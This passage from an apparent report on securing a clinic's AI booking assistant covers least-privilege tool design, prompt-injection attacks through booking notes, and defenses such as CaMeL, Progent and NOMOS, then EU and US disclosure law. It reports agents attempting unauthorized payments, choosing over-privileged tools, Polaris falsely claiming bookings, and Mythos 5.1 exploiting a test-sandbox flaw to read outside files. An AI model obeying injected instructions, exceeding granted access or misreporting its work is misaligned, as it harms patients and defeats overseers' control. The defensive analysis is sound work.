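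Fixing a tool's arguments moves choices from the model into ordinary code. An open texting tool takes a phone number and a message, and the model writes both. A restricted one takes only a booking number, which the tool's code uses to look up the patient's phone number and fill the date and time into a template.

Read-only access can be hard to get because online services often offer only coarse permissions. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined ready-made connections between chatbots and other services, and found that ChatGPT's connection to Google Calendar requested access to 12 operations when its listed functions needed 5. The extra access covered changing and deleting events, although the product was described as read-only. *OAuthHub* (2026) found that apps connected to Google accounts may have to fetch raw data and filter it themselves because Google's permissions aren't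 fine enough. The vendor of the clinic's assistant might have to do the same, reading the whole calendar and removing the names before the model sees it. This would prevent the model from leaking the names, but an intruder on the vendor's server could still get them.

Limiting credentials to the current user requires the software to know who the user is. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists it as a common mistake not to pass the user's identity to the systems behind the agent, so that every request runs with the agent's own, wider permissions. Patients of a small clinic seldom have accounts, but the vendor can text a one-time code to the number on file and open only that patient's bookings after the patient enters it.

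Human approval works best for rare and serious actions. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of an agent's work in Gmail, and between 18 and 60 percent of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the user was. At those rates, staff at a clinic with 300 requests a month would have to review 54 to 180 of them. People who see that many prompts may start approving them without reading. A clinic could reasonably ask a receptionist to approve the cancellation of a whole day's appointments, but not every change of time.

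OWASP says that rate limits reduce this kind of damage but don't prevent it. With a cap of 60 texts a day, an intruder would need 34 days to send 2,000 false bills. Somebody would surely notice before then, but the first 60 patients would still get a false bill.

### Prompt injection, and why the check belongs outside the model

A language model takes in the vendor's instructions, the patient's message and the contents of the calendar as one run of text, and it can't reliably tell instructions from information. Prompt injection exploits this by putting instructions into the material the model reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the injection direct when the user supplies the instructions. In an indirect injection, an attacker leaves them in a web page, an email or a database, and the model reads them later while working for someone else. In the clinic, anyone who books an appointment could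 do this by typing instructions to the assistant into the "reason for visit" field.

Security specialists put prompt injection first on OWASP's list for the third year running, although a ranking by recorded incidents would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because companies defend heavily against it and few clean cases reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers had rarely tried it. OWASP's advice, which applies either way, is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions and to limit in advance what the model may do and what its output can reach.

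An instruction in the system prompt is a poor way to restrict tool use, because it is just one more piece of text in the same run. The medical scheduler that Lei and colleagues tested had only its system prompt to keep it from recommending medicines. Ordinary code outside the model can check each tool call and refuse a forbidden one, whatever text led to it.

Not every product has such a check. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. By default, all three limited which tools a model could call, but none checked whether the values in a call were allowed. In a demonstration with LangChain and a simulated payment service, a call that redirected a merchant's income to an attacker's account succeeded. The same call failed when Mellafe Zuvic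 added a gate that compared the account with a list the operator had written. Developers can add such a gate themselves, so the clinic should ask whether its vendor did.

The list of permitted phone numbers has to come from people or trusted records. If the model could add to it, a prompt injection could make the model add a number just before sending the text. The gate can also have bugs. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's gate accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because comparing it with the maximum didn't catch it. The corrected version refused all 48 prepared tricks. It also refused 29 unauthorized calls from another model that read each refusal and tried again.

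This matters more for cheap products. In a related test of 27 models, the 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorized action in an average of 60 percent of attacks, compared with 19 percent for the 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely within each group, and the test blocked the actions, so these figures count attempts, not successful thefts. But a vendor of appointment software is likely to choose a low-cost model.

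Agents can also use more access than they need when nobody is attacking them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30 percent of the time.

### How two harmless tools leak patient data

Together, the calendar and texting tools can leak the whole appointment list, even though the calendar tool can't send anything and the texting tool holds no information about patients. An attacker could make a booking that contains an instruction to text tomorrow's appointments to a certain number. When the assistant next reads the calendar to help another patient, it may follow the instruction using only tools that the clinic had approved.

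*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) locates the danger in agents that read material from outsiders and can also take actions that matter. A clinic therefore has to review tools in pairs as well as singly. Three tools make three pairs, which a clinic can review in an afternoon, but ten tools make 45. Removing the texting tool would still leave the booking tool, which the model could use to copy one patient's details into a note that another patient can open. Even without both tools, the model could put patients' details into its reply to whoever is chatting. Restricting what the assistant reads therefore protects patients better than removing the texting tool.

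Allowing texts only to approved numbers, as a vendor may propose, helps less than one might expect because it doesn't restrict what the texts contain. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a company that permits email, where an injected instruction can still cause sensitive data to be sent out in a plausible message.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested this with a coding agent that had to send a status report to an approved service. In the attacks, an injected instruction told the agent to send a secret to the same service. Their results show how hard it is to block one without the other:

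| Control | Secrets sent in the attacks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No network access | None | Succeeded in 6 of 8 runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another |
| Delivery to approved addresses only | Some | Uploads worked again |
| The same, but refusing any message that contains a whole line from the secret file | Two attacks in the larger set got through by leaving out the start of the line | All succeeded |

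A small further experiment allowed only messages that matched an exact template. This blocked both attacks, but also two harmless reports with slightly different formatting. When the check ignored such differences, it passed the harmless reports and still blocked the attacks. These results come from only a few runs with a single model, and they don't measure how well the controls would resist a determined attacker. They do support using a template for the clinic's texts, because searching messages for secrets requires anticipating every way to disguise one.

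### The clinic's permissions, rewritten

| Tool | As delivered | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Returns every appointment, with name, doctor and reason | Returns free slots and, after a one-time code, the current patient's own future bookings |
| Write bookings | Creates, changes or deletes any entry and adds a free-text note | Creates, moves or cancels that patient's bookings; takes the type of visit from a fixed list; no notes; three changes per conversation |
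| Send texts | Sends any message to any number | Sends one of four templates to the number on file, with the date and time filled in by software; 60 texts a day |

The attack through the booking note now fails at every step. The attacker can no longer write a note, the calendar no longer returns text that other patients wrote, and the texting tool doesn't accept a phone number or a message. A manipulated assistant could still cancel the current patient's own appointment or send an unnecessary reminder.

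The templates shouldn't name the doctor. A text that mentions a cancer specialist tells anyone who picks up the phone something about the patient.

The clinic has no phone number on file for new patients, so the assistant has to text a code to whatever number they type. A prankster could use this to pester a stranger, but a cap of three codes per number per day keeps the nuisance small.

The restrictions will block some ordinary requests. A patient can no longer leave a note about needing an interpreter, and a man can't move his elderly mother's appointment unless she reads him the code from her phone. The front desk has to handle these cases. The assistant could still book follow-up visits without seeing past appointments if the calendar software gave it only the earliest suitable date.

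A check outside the model also catches ordinary mistakes. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes Polaris, a commercial phone agent that schedules medical appointments. It sometimes told patients that it had booked an appointment when it hadn't. According to its developers, adding a program that looked for each appointment in the scheduling system cut such errors from 0.49 to 0.13 percent of interactions.

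The clinic can write down these permissions, but the vendor has to build the narrower tools. The clinic can then test them by posing as an invented patient and asking for someone else's appointment and for a text to a number that isn't on file.

### What enforced permissions cost

Restrictions are useful only if the product still does its job. Several research groups have measured both security and task performance on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday work with bank accounts, Slack messages, travel bookings, email and calendars. In some runs, the material the agent reads contains a hidden instruction planted by an attacker. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

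Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (2025) to prevent the text an agent reads from changing which actions it takes. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that calls the tools. A second model extracts information from emails and other untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks that history before each tool call. If the user asks when a meeting mentioned in an email starts, the email can supply a wrong time, but it can't add a step that forwards the inbox.

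*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks its tool calls against a set of rules. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which values. A request to read one email from Alice might produce a rule that allows only a search for that sender and subject. As the agent learns more, the language model proposes new rules. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, checks whether the new rules allow anything the old ones didn't. Stricter rules take effect at once, and looser ones need approval. Only 6 percent of updates on the AgentDojo benchmark needed approval.

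Both designs derive their rules from the user's request, whereas *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) derives them from the company's written policy. A language model turns the policy into candidate rules. Simple checks repair or discard the faulty ones, and a gate enforces those that remain. The gate relies on facts from tool results and the user's messages, never on statements the model generates.

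| System and test | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed with no attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, all of AgentDojo | Down to zero with some models | 84% → 77% |
| Progent, all of AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, banking only, rerun by Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, banking only | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |

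CaMeL's effect on task completion depended heavily on the model. Yu and colleagues note that the share of tasks completed fell by 3 to 32 percentage points across six configurations. Progent's better result came from a test in which the user approved every looser rule, so a more careful user might have stopped more attacks. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut attack success from 70.3 to 3.9 percent.

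The two banking rows used the same small open-weight model and the same tasks, but the comparison comes from NOMOS's developers. With only 16 ordinary tasks, the difference in how well the two systems handled them could be chance. In most of Progent's failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient. Rules based on that request couldn't specify an account, so they allowed payment to the attacker's. NOMOS had a fixed rule that money may go only to recipients the user has named or paid before. That rule stopped the attacks, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill from a new recipient.

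NOMOS's zero is convincing within limits, because the agent tried to pay the attacker or use the attacker's password in 122 of the 288 attack runs, and the gate blocked every attempt. But in another 8 runs, the injected instruction led the agent to send money to somebody the user had paid before, which the rule allows. The clinic's texting tool has the same weakness, since it can't text a stranger but can send a patient a reminder that nobody asked for.

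Enforcement can also improve an agent's work. On a simulated airline help desk, the small model broke the airline's rules in 66.3 percent of the actions that changed a booking or other record. With the gate, this fell to 2.6 percent, and the agent completed somewhat more tasks because it could look for a permitted solution after each refusal.

Badly written rules can stop a product from working at all. One candidate rule required customers to identify themselves before any action, which blocked the two lookups that identify them. Without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules would have been unworkable. Having a language model judge each request instead can also lead to mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose the smallest sufficient set of permissions, commercial models found it 70 to 83 percent of the time and open-weight models 20 to 34 percent. MiniScope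 calculates the set instead, and adds only 1 to 6 percent to the agent's running time.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports a much worse result for agents that type commands into a computer's shell. It adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to these agents. Neither adaptation measurably improved security, and Progent cut task completion by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models with results. These findings may not hold for the original systems. The shell is a likely cause. One command can read, delete or send almost anything, so a rule about which tool the agent may use does little to limit what the agent can do. OWASP advises against such open-ended tools, and an appointment assistant doesn't need one.

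A fixed policy also helps protect the clinic from malicious users. Progent and CaMeL treat the user's request as trustworthy, which is sensible for an agent that reads its owner's email, but anyone who opens the clinic's website can make requests. Rules that adapt to the request would give a malicious patient whatever access the request seemed to need.

### Harm that needs no tool

All these systems govern tool calls. Shi and colleagues state that Progent doesn't handle attacks on an agent's text output, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists this among its main limitations. Much of the risk in an appointment assistant lies in its text output.

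Patients brought up symptoms unprompted in 2.74 percent of Polaris's scheduling calls, which would be about eight conversations a month in a clinic that has 300. If the assistant tells one of those patients that chest pain is probably a strained muscle, the patient may stay at home, and restricting the calendar and texting tools can't prevent that. The clinic could treat the reply as another tool and fix its arguments too, so that any mention of a symptom produces a prepared message with the clinic's phone number. That would still depend on an imperfect filter to recognize the symptom. Using prepared replies for everything would prevent the bad advice, but the clinic would then hardly need a general-purpose model.

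Text can also do damage when someone acts on it. The assistant can't open the full patient list, but a receptionist can. If the assistant writes a program that copies the list and the receptionist runs it, the program uses the receptionist's access, and the limits on the assistant don't apply. Nor do they apply when someone copies a persuasive message and sends it from a private phone. Limits on staff accounts help, such as a cap on how many records one person can export.

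How much harm this route adds depends on what the person could have done anyway. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring the difference as a ratio:

*U* = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

The people without the model can still use search engines and other ordinary tools. Vaccaro and colleagues would also test the model alone, to see whether the people contribute anything or just pass on its answer. If 5 of 50 receptionists can write a working program to copy the patient list without the assistant, and 30 of 50 can with its help, *U* is 6.

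The ratio does not show how many people could do harm. An increase from 1 receptionist to 6 also gives a ratio of 6, though it involves far fewer people. If nobody succeeds without the model, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. But in a small study, the lack of unaided successes could easily be luck. If a tenth of people can do something unaided, a group of ten will include none of them about 35 percent of the time.

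Good measurements are scarce. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found missing control conditions, groups that were too small, and methods too different to compare. A large gain on paper may also shrink in practice, as in the biology studies that CSIS described.

It is more useful for a buyer to compare the clinic's assistant with the chatbots people already have. By that measure, the assistant adds little for most of the public, but more for a receptionist whose work computer blocks other chatbots and for a worried patient who believes an answer because it comes from the clinic.

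Tool restrictions can also fail to limit access, since they are software and may have flaws. Models in tests have sometimes used access that nobody meant to give them. For example, an outside partner of Anthropic saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its isolated test environment to read files outside it.

### Which harms the clinic's restrictions contain

This table assumes that the vendor has built the rewritten permissions and that they work as described.

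| Harm | Contained? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant texts the appointment list to a stranger | Contained | It can't read other patients' bookings, choose a number or write its own text |
| An intruder uses the assistant to text false bills to patients | Contained | The tool sends only the four templates |
| The assistant deletes the whole calendar | Contained | It can change only the current patient's bookings, three times per conversation |
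| The assistant itself attacks another website | Contained | It can't run programs or open other connections |
| Someone cancels another patient's appointment | Partly | The attacker needs the patient's phone or a code read from it |
| Someone learns a patient's illness from past bookings | Partly | The assistant can't see them, but staff can paste them into the chat |
| The assistant claims to have made a booking that doesn't exist | Partly | A check against the calendar catches most such errors |
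| Outsiders use the assistant for their own work at the vendor's or clinic's expense | Partly | Token limits cap the cost of each conversation |
| A patient relies on wrong medical advice in a reply | Not contained | The reply needs no tool |
| Staff rely on a bad summary or a wrong ranking of callers | Not contained | Staff act on the text themselves |
| Somebody runs a harmful program that the assistant wrote | Not contained | The program uses that person's access |
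| Somebody copies a persuasive false message and sends it from another phone | Not contained | The message leaves through a channel the clinic doesn't control |
| A thief uses the vendor's stolen access key to run the same model with other tools | Not contained | The clinic's limits apply only inside the product |

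## What must developers, vendors and buyers disclose by law?

The harms that tool restrictions can't contain, such as bad medical advice or a wrong ranking of callers, come from abilities the clinic may not know about. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the US government's purchasing rules require a vendor to give an ordinary buyer a list of these abilities. Both require some disclosure, but most of it either doesn't go to the clinic or doesn't cover extra abilities.

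### What the developer must tell the vendor in the EU

The AI Act calls the clinic's vendor the "provider" of an AI system and the clinic its "deployer". The developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which Article 3 defines as one that can competently perform many distinct tasks "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The rules for such models therefore still apply when a developer sells one only for bookings.

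Article 53 requires developers to prepare two sets of documentation. The first describes how they trained and tested the model and includes its evaluation results. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request it. The second is for companies that plan to build the model into their own systems, such as the clinic's vendor, and must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

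That phrase could cover abilities beyond the vendor's job. A vendor who doesn't know that a model can rank patients by urgency, for example, has a poor understanding of its capabilities. But the minimum contents listed in Annex XII are narrower. They include the tasks the model is intended to perform, the acceptable use policy, the number of parameters, the types of input and output, the license and information about the training data. The list has no item for other abilities or for evaluation results. A developer could complete every item and still leave the vendor knowing little about what the model can do, although the vendor could argue that the developer had not met the general duty.

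Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers both sets of documentation and includes a standard form that marks which items are for authorities and which are for vendors. Developers who sign the code also agree to answer vendors' requests for further information needed to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. The clinic's vendor could use this commitment to ask whether the developer has tested the model on ranking patients.

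Developers may protect trade secrets, and Article 53 exempts free, open-source models from this duty if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless they pose a systemic risk. A vendor that builds on an exempt model may receive no documentation, though it can download the weights and run its own tests.

Article 53 entitles only the vendor to this information, which is the biggest gap for the clinic. A retailer that builds its own shopping assistant on a rented model counts as the provider of that assistant, so it can get the documentation directly.

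A vendor that fine-tunes a model could take on the developer's duties if the modification uses a third as much computing as the original training, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm article. Appointment vendors are unlikely to come close. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on 3,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each takes about 1.8 × 10^18 operations. If the original training took 10^25 operations, the threshold is nearly two million times what the fine-tuning uses.

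Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists model evaluations, incident reports and adequate cybersecurity. Under Article 55, the evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

These duties can require a developer to look for abilities that nobody advertised. But they concern dangers to society, so a model's ability to infer illnesses from a clinic's calendar would probably not count as a systemic risk. Article 55 also doesn't require the developer to share its findings with buyers.

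### The legal purpose is what the vendor writes down

Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the vendor describes the assistant only as a booking tool, its intended purpose under the law is booking, whatever else the model can do.

The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. A receptionist pasting in a referral letter is an example. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that this leaves unclear whose intention counts. The Act seems to answer that by defining intended purpose as the use the provider intends. It is harder to say which misuse is foreseeable, because somebody will try almost anything a general-purpose model can do.

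Foreseeable misuse matters most for high-risk systems, which include systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and education, and some products subject to safety law. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The instructions for a triage system might therefore have to warn that it also gives convincing but unreliable advice on drug doses.

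This is the closest the Act comes to requiring vendors to tell buyers about extra abilities. But it covers only abilities that create such risks, and it doesn't apply to an ordinary booking assistant, which isn't high-risk.

A vendor can't keep a more general product out of the high-risk category through its terms of service alone. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

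The draft could discourage vendors of narrow products from disclosing extra abilities. If a vendor advertises that its assistant "can also assess symptoms", that use becomes part of the sales material and therefore perhaps part of the product's legal purpose. Vendors can avoid this risk by not mentioning the ability.

The vendor could instead state each ability with a limit, for example, "The underlying model can rank callers by urgency. Do not use the assistant for this." That would fit the draft's requirement that limits be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials. A cautious lawyer might still advise silence, because the draft gives particular weight to whether a high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable, and the vendor would admit both by giving the warning.

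### When a buyer takes on the vendor's duties

Suppose the clinic has its front desk routinely use the system to rank callers. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its legal provider. The clinic would then be responsible for risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a formal assessment of whether the system complies with the Act.

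Ranking callers could make the assistant high-risk under the Act, which lists triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use. A medical device that needs a third-party assessment is also high-risk. Ranking callers only to fill an open appointment may fall into neither category.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a European research center, gives examples of when a user becomes a provider. A company that uses a general chat system to build a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether a company does so if its HR staff rank applicants themselves but use a general assistant to summarize résumés and compare skills. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series and have an interest in where the threshold is set, but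 the concern is reasonable. On a strict reading, a clinic with four employees might have to complete the paperwork required of a provider because its receptionist regularly asked a general assistant which patients should be seen first.

Article 25 also assumes that someone chooses the new purpose. CERRE points out that an agent connected to an organization's systems may do things that belong to a high-risk use nobody deployed it for. Suppose the clinic's assistant offers a canceled slot first to the patient whose message sounds most urgent. It has ranked patients, although neither the vendor nor the clinic decided that it should.

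A buyer that becomes a provider can demand information from the original provider. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this can include technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But a vendor doesn't have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. By setting this limit, the vendor helps keep its system out of the high-risk category and also avoids having to help a clinic that ignores the limit. This is fair to the vendor, but a clinic that gradually starts using the system to rank patients, without noticing the change, may get no help.

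The vendor may also replace the model. In a high-risk system, that can require a new assessment if the first one did not cover the change. The Act doesn't require the vendor of an ordinary booking assistant to tell the clinic about the replacement.

Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The main dates are now:

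| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Developers' duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| August 2, 2027 | Developers' duties for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as emergency triage |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products subject to safety law, such as some medical devices |

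*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the amendments did not postpone the duty on systems that interact directly with people. A vendor in the EU must therefore already make sure patients know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. The vendor doesn't have to tell patients or the clinic what else the system can do.

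### What US agencies must ask for

US federal agencies have their own rules for buying AI. These rules give private clinics no rights, but a clinic run by the Department of Veterans Affairs would have to follow them.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, sets the rules in memoranda. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers contracts for which agencies seek offers from the end of September 2025 onward. It leaves most of the work to the agency buying the system, which must identify reasonably foreseeable uses and, as far as practicable, test the products on offer to understand their capabilities and limitations. The contract must let the agency keep testing after the purchase, using data the vendor can't see, and must not stop the agency from sharing the results internally.

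Because M-25-22 starts from foreseeable uses, an agency that buys a booking assistant has to consider whether staff might use it to rank callers, even if the vendor never mentions that use. This is an advantage over rules that start from the vendor's description. But the vendor doesn't have to volunteer what the model can do. Even for new AI features, M-25-22 says only that agencies "should consider" requiring vendors to give notice.

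M-25-22 also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI. An agency has to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and has substantial functions besides AI. A stand-alone appointment assistant would probably fall under the rules, because AI is its main function. A popular calendar program with the same assistant among its many features probably would not, even though the model has the same abilities in both. Other exclusions cover national security systems, intelligence agencies and AI that contractors use incidentally.

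OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, requires more paperwork from vendors. It carries out an executive order under which the language models that agencies buy must be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies have to request four things, some of which can also help a buyer find out about extra abilities:

| Required item | What it may show about extra abilities |
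|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Uses the developer forbids, some of which the model may be capable of |
| Model, system or data cards | Results of tests on subjects unrelated to the product's job |
| Tutorials, guides or similar resources | Other uses the developer promotes |
| A way for users to report biased or untruthful output | Little or nothing |

Agencies must also request information about models built into other products. An agency buying an appointment assistant therefore has to ask about the model inside it, whereas a private clinic would have to think of asking on its own. OMB acknowledges that when an agency buys through an intermediary, the information it can get depends on whether the developer cooperates.

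For some uses, M-26-04 lets agencies ask for more, including system prompts, the types of output that filters block, and any fine-tuning or other controls the vendor has added. This would help a buyer distinguish what the model can do from what the product allows. The requests should concern truthfulness and neutrality, but a footnote lets agencies use the answers more broadly when comparing offers if they announce the criteria in advance. An agency can therefore look for extra abilities in a system card, but M-26-04 doesn't require the card to list them.

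M-26-04 advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible. Agencies don't have to apply these rules to models they get under free, open-source licenses. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

The General Services Administration's newer contract clause, in force since October 2026, helps agencies test a replacement model but mainly concerns data. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the June proposal as setting requirements for data protection, intellectual property and AI development. According to another law firm, PilieroMazza, the proposed clause applied only where a language model would process government data.

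The March draft was broader. The contractors' association PSC (2026) objected that it might limit the government's access to commercial AI, and Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* describes strong industry criticism of its scope and its ban on foreign AI components. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) reports that when the agency issued the clause, some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice. This suggests that a broader duty to disclose would meet resistance even from vendors who want the government's business.

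### Medical software, where use decides the rules

A product's intended use determines whether medical device law covers it. In the EU, this is the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also consider the circumstances in which a company sells the product.

The definition of a medical device in US law excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, and the law lists appointment schedules as an example. The definition also excludes some software that supports health professionals' decisions, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The second exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients.

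In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested GPT-4 and Llama 3, neither of which had FDA authorization to support clinical decisions. The models readily gave the kind of advice that would normally come from a regulated device, which shows that a model can do a device's work even if no one has sold it as a device. Both models are now old, and the study doesn't show how often patients receive or follow such advice.

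A good reason not to regulate models by ability alone is that any general-purpose chatbot able to give medical advice might then need approval as a medical device before anyone could use it to plan a vacation. But when regulation depends on the claimed use, regulators ask for evidence mainly about that use. The maker of a triage tool has to show that it ranks patients safely, but not that its model can also write computer programs. The vendor of a booking assistant may not have to show a medical regulator anything, even if its model can give medical advice.

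Rules based on each product's purpose can also miss problems that arise between products. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of an operation and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterward. An update that makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients could make the second less reliable, even though nobody changed it. The clinic would have a similar problem if staff pasted the assistant's letter summaries into a regulated triage tool, because the tool's approval would not show that it works when a summary leaves out an allergy.

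For the clinic, small changes in how people sell or use the assistant can matter more than a change of model:

| Situation | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| The assistant only books appointments | It is not a medical device, and not high-risk under the AI Act |
| A patient asks about a medicine and the assistant answers | One answer probably doesn't change the intended purpose, but someone may be liable if the advice causes harm |
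| The vendor advertises the assistant as a symptom checker | It may be a medical device, and the vendor is responsible for compliance |
| The clinic tells staff to use the assistant to rank urgent cases | Device law may apply now, and the clinic may become the provider under the AI Act once the high-risk rules start |

The clinic can avoid the last situation by forbidding that use in writing and checking whether staff comply. If it wants the assistant to rank callers, it should get legal advice first and buy a product meant for triage.

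### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who must inform whom | Main information | Does it cover abilities beyond the stated purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer informs vendor, and authorities on request | Capabilities, limitations, intended tasks and use policy | Perhaps, under the general duty, but not in the minimum list for vendors |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developer informs authorities | Serious incidents, along with duties to evaluate the model and reduce risks | Only where they could contribute to large-scale harm |
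| AI Act, high-risk systems | Vendor informs buyer | Instructions for use, including risks from foreseeable misuse | Only where they create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| AI Act, changed purpose | Original vendor informs the new provider | Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes | No, and the vendor can often opt out |
| M-25-22 | Vendor gives the agency access for testing | Whatever the agency's tests reveal | Only if the agency looks for them |
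| M-26-04 | Vendor informs agency | Use policy and model, system or data cards | Only if the documents happen to describe them |
| Medical device law | Manufacturer informs regulators and users | Evidence and instructions for the intended use | Generally not |

### Should vendors have to disclose extra abilities?

The strongest reason for a duty to disclose is that many buyers would otherwise pay to learn the same facts. If 500 clinics each ran the full test plan on the same assistant, they would spend about $2.35 million in total. The vendor could run one set of tests for all of them, and the developer may already know many of the answers.

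Existing law adds to the need for this documentation. Article 25 can make a buyer responsible for a new purpose, and M-25-22 tells agencies to anticipate foreseeable uses. A buyer who doesn't know what the model can do will find it harder to meet that responsibility or anticipate those uses.

Cost is a serious objection to a broad duty to disclose. No test can show that a list of abilities is complete, so a vendor that had to disclose "all capabilities" would probably protect itself with hundreds of pages of vague warnings. A large company could afford this more easily than a small one, and few clinics would read the warnings.

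A duty to share what the vendor already knows would be much cheaper. The vendor would name the model and version, pass on the developer's documentation and report any off-label abilities its own tests had found. But a vendor could then keep its disclosure short by testing very little, so lawmakers could require a few tests for each type of product, such as medical questions for any assistant that talks to patients. A first round of tests as small as the clinic's would cost a vendor only about $50 in computing, plus staff time.

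Trade secrecy is a better reason for a vendor to withhold how it built its product than to withhold what the model can do. A competitor can learn a rented model's abilities by renting it too, but can't easily get the vendor's fine-tuning data or system prompt. The model's name falls between the two. A vendor may fear that a customer who knows the name will rent the model directly and build a cheaper assistant. But without the name, the clinic can't find the system card or test the same model. A disclosure law that let the vendor withhold the name would therefore achieve little, and the vendor could protect the name with a confidentiality agreement instead.

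Whether disclosure helps attackers depends on how detailed it is. Telling a clinic that its assistant's model can write programs helps them little, since people discovered that Pepper could do this just by asking it. A working prompt that gets past the vendor's filter would be much more useful to an attacker. A law can require disclosure of an ability without requiring disclosure of how to get around the filter.

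For a few abilities, such as help with biological weapons, disclosing in detail how well the model performs could be dangerous. In these cases, the developer should give the details to regulators and evaluators and tell buyers only what they need to use the product safely. A virology test score would be unlikely to change which booking assistant a clinic chooses.

Only a narrow disclosure duty therefore seems worthwhile. The EU could create much of it by requiring vendors to give buyers the Article 53 documentation, with trade secrets removed. It should also add the missing item on known abilities, and make clear that describing an ability and warning against its use does not make it part of the product's purpose. Otherwise, vendors would still be safest not disclosing such abilities.

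The benefit is harder to estimate than the cost. A disclosure helps only if someone at the clinic reads it and changes a permission, a staff rule or the choice of product, and there seems to be no good evidence on how often small buyers would do this. A buyer might also mistake a short list of abilities for a complete one and worry less. Lawmakers could first require disclosure for products that handle health records or money, where a missed ability can do the most damage, and check whether buyers act on what they learn.

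## What should a record of extra abilities say, and when does it expire?

Until vendors have to disclose a model's extra abilities, the clinic has to list them itself. It can take some of this information from documents developers already publish, but these leave out much of what a buyer needs.

### What model cards and system cards leave out

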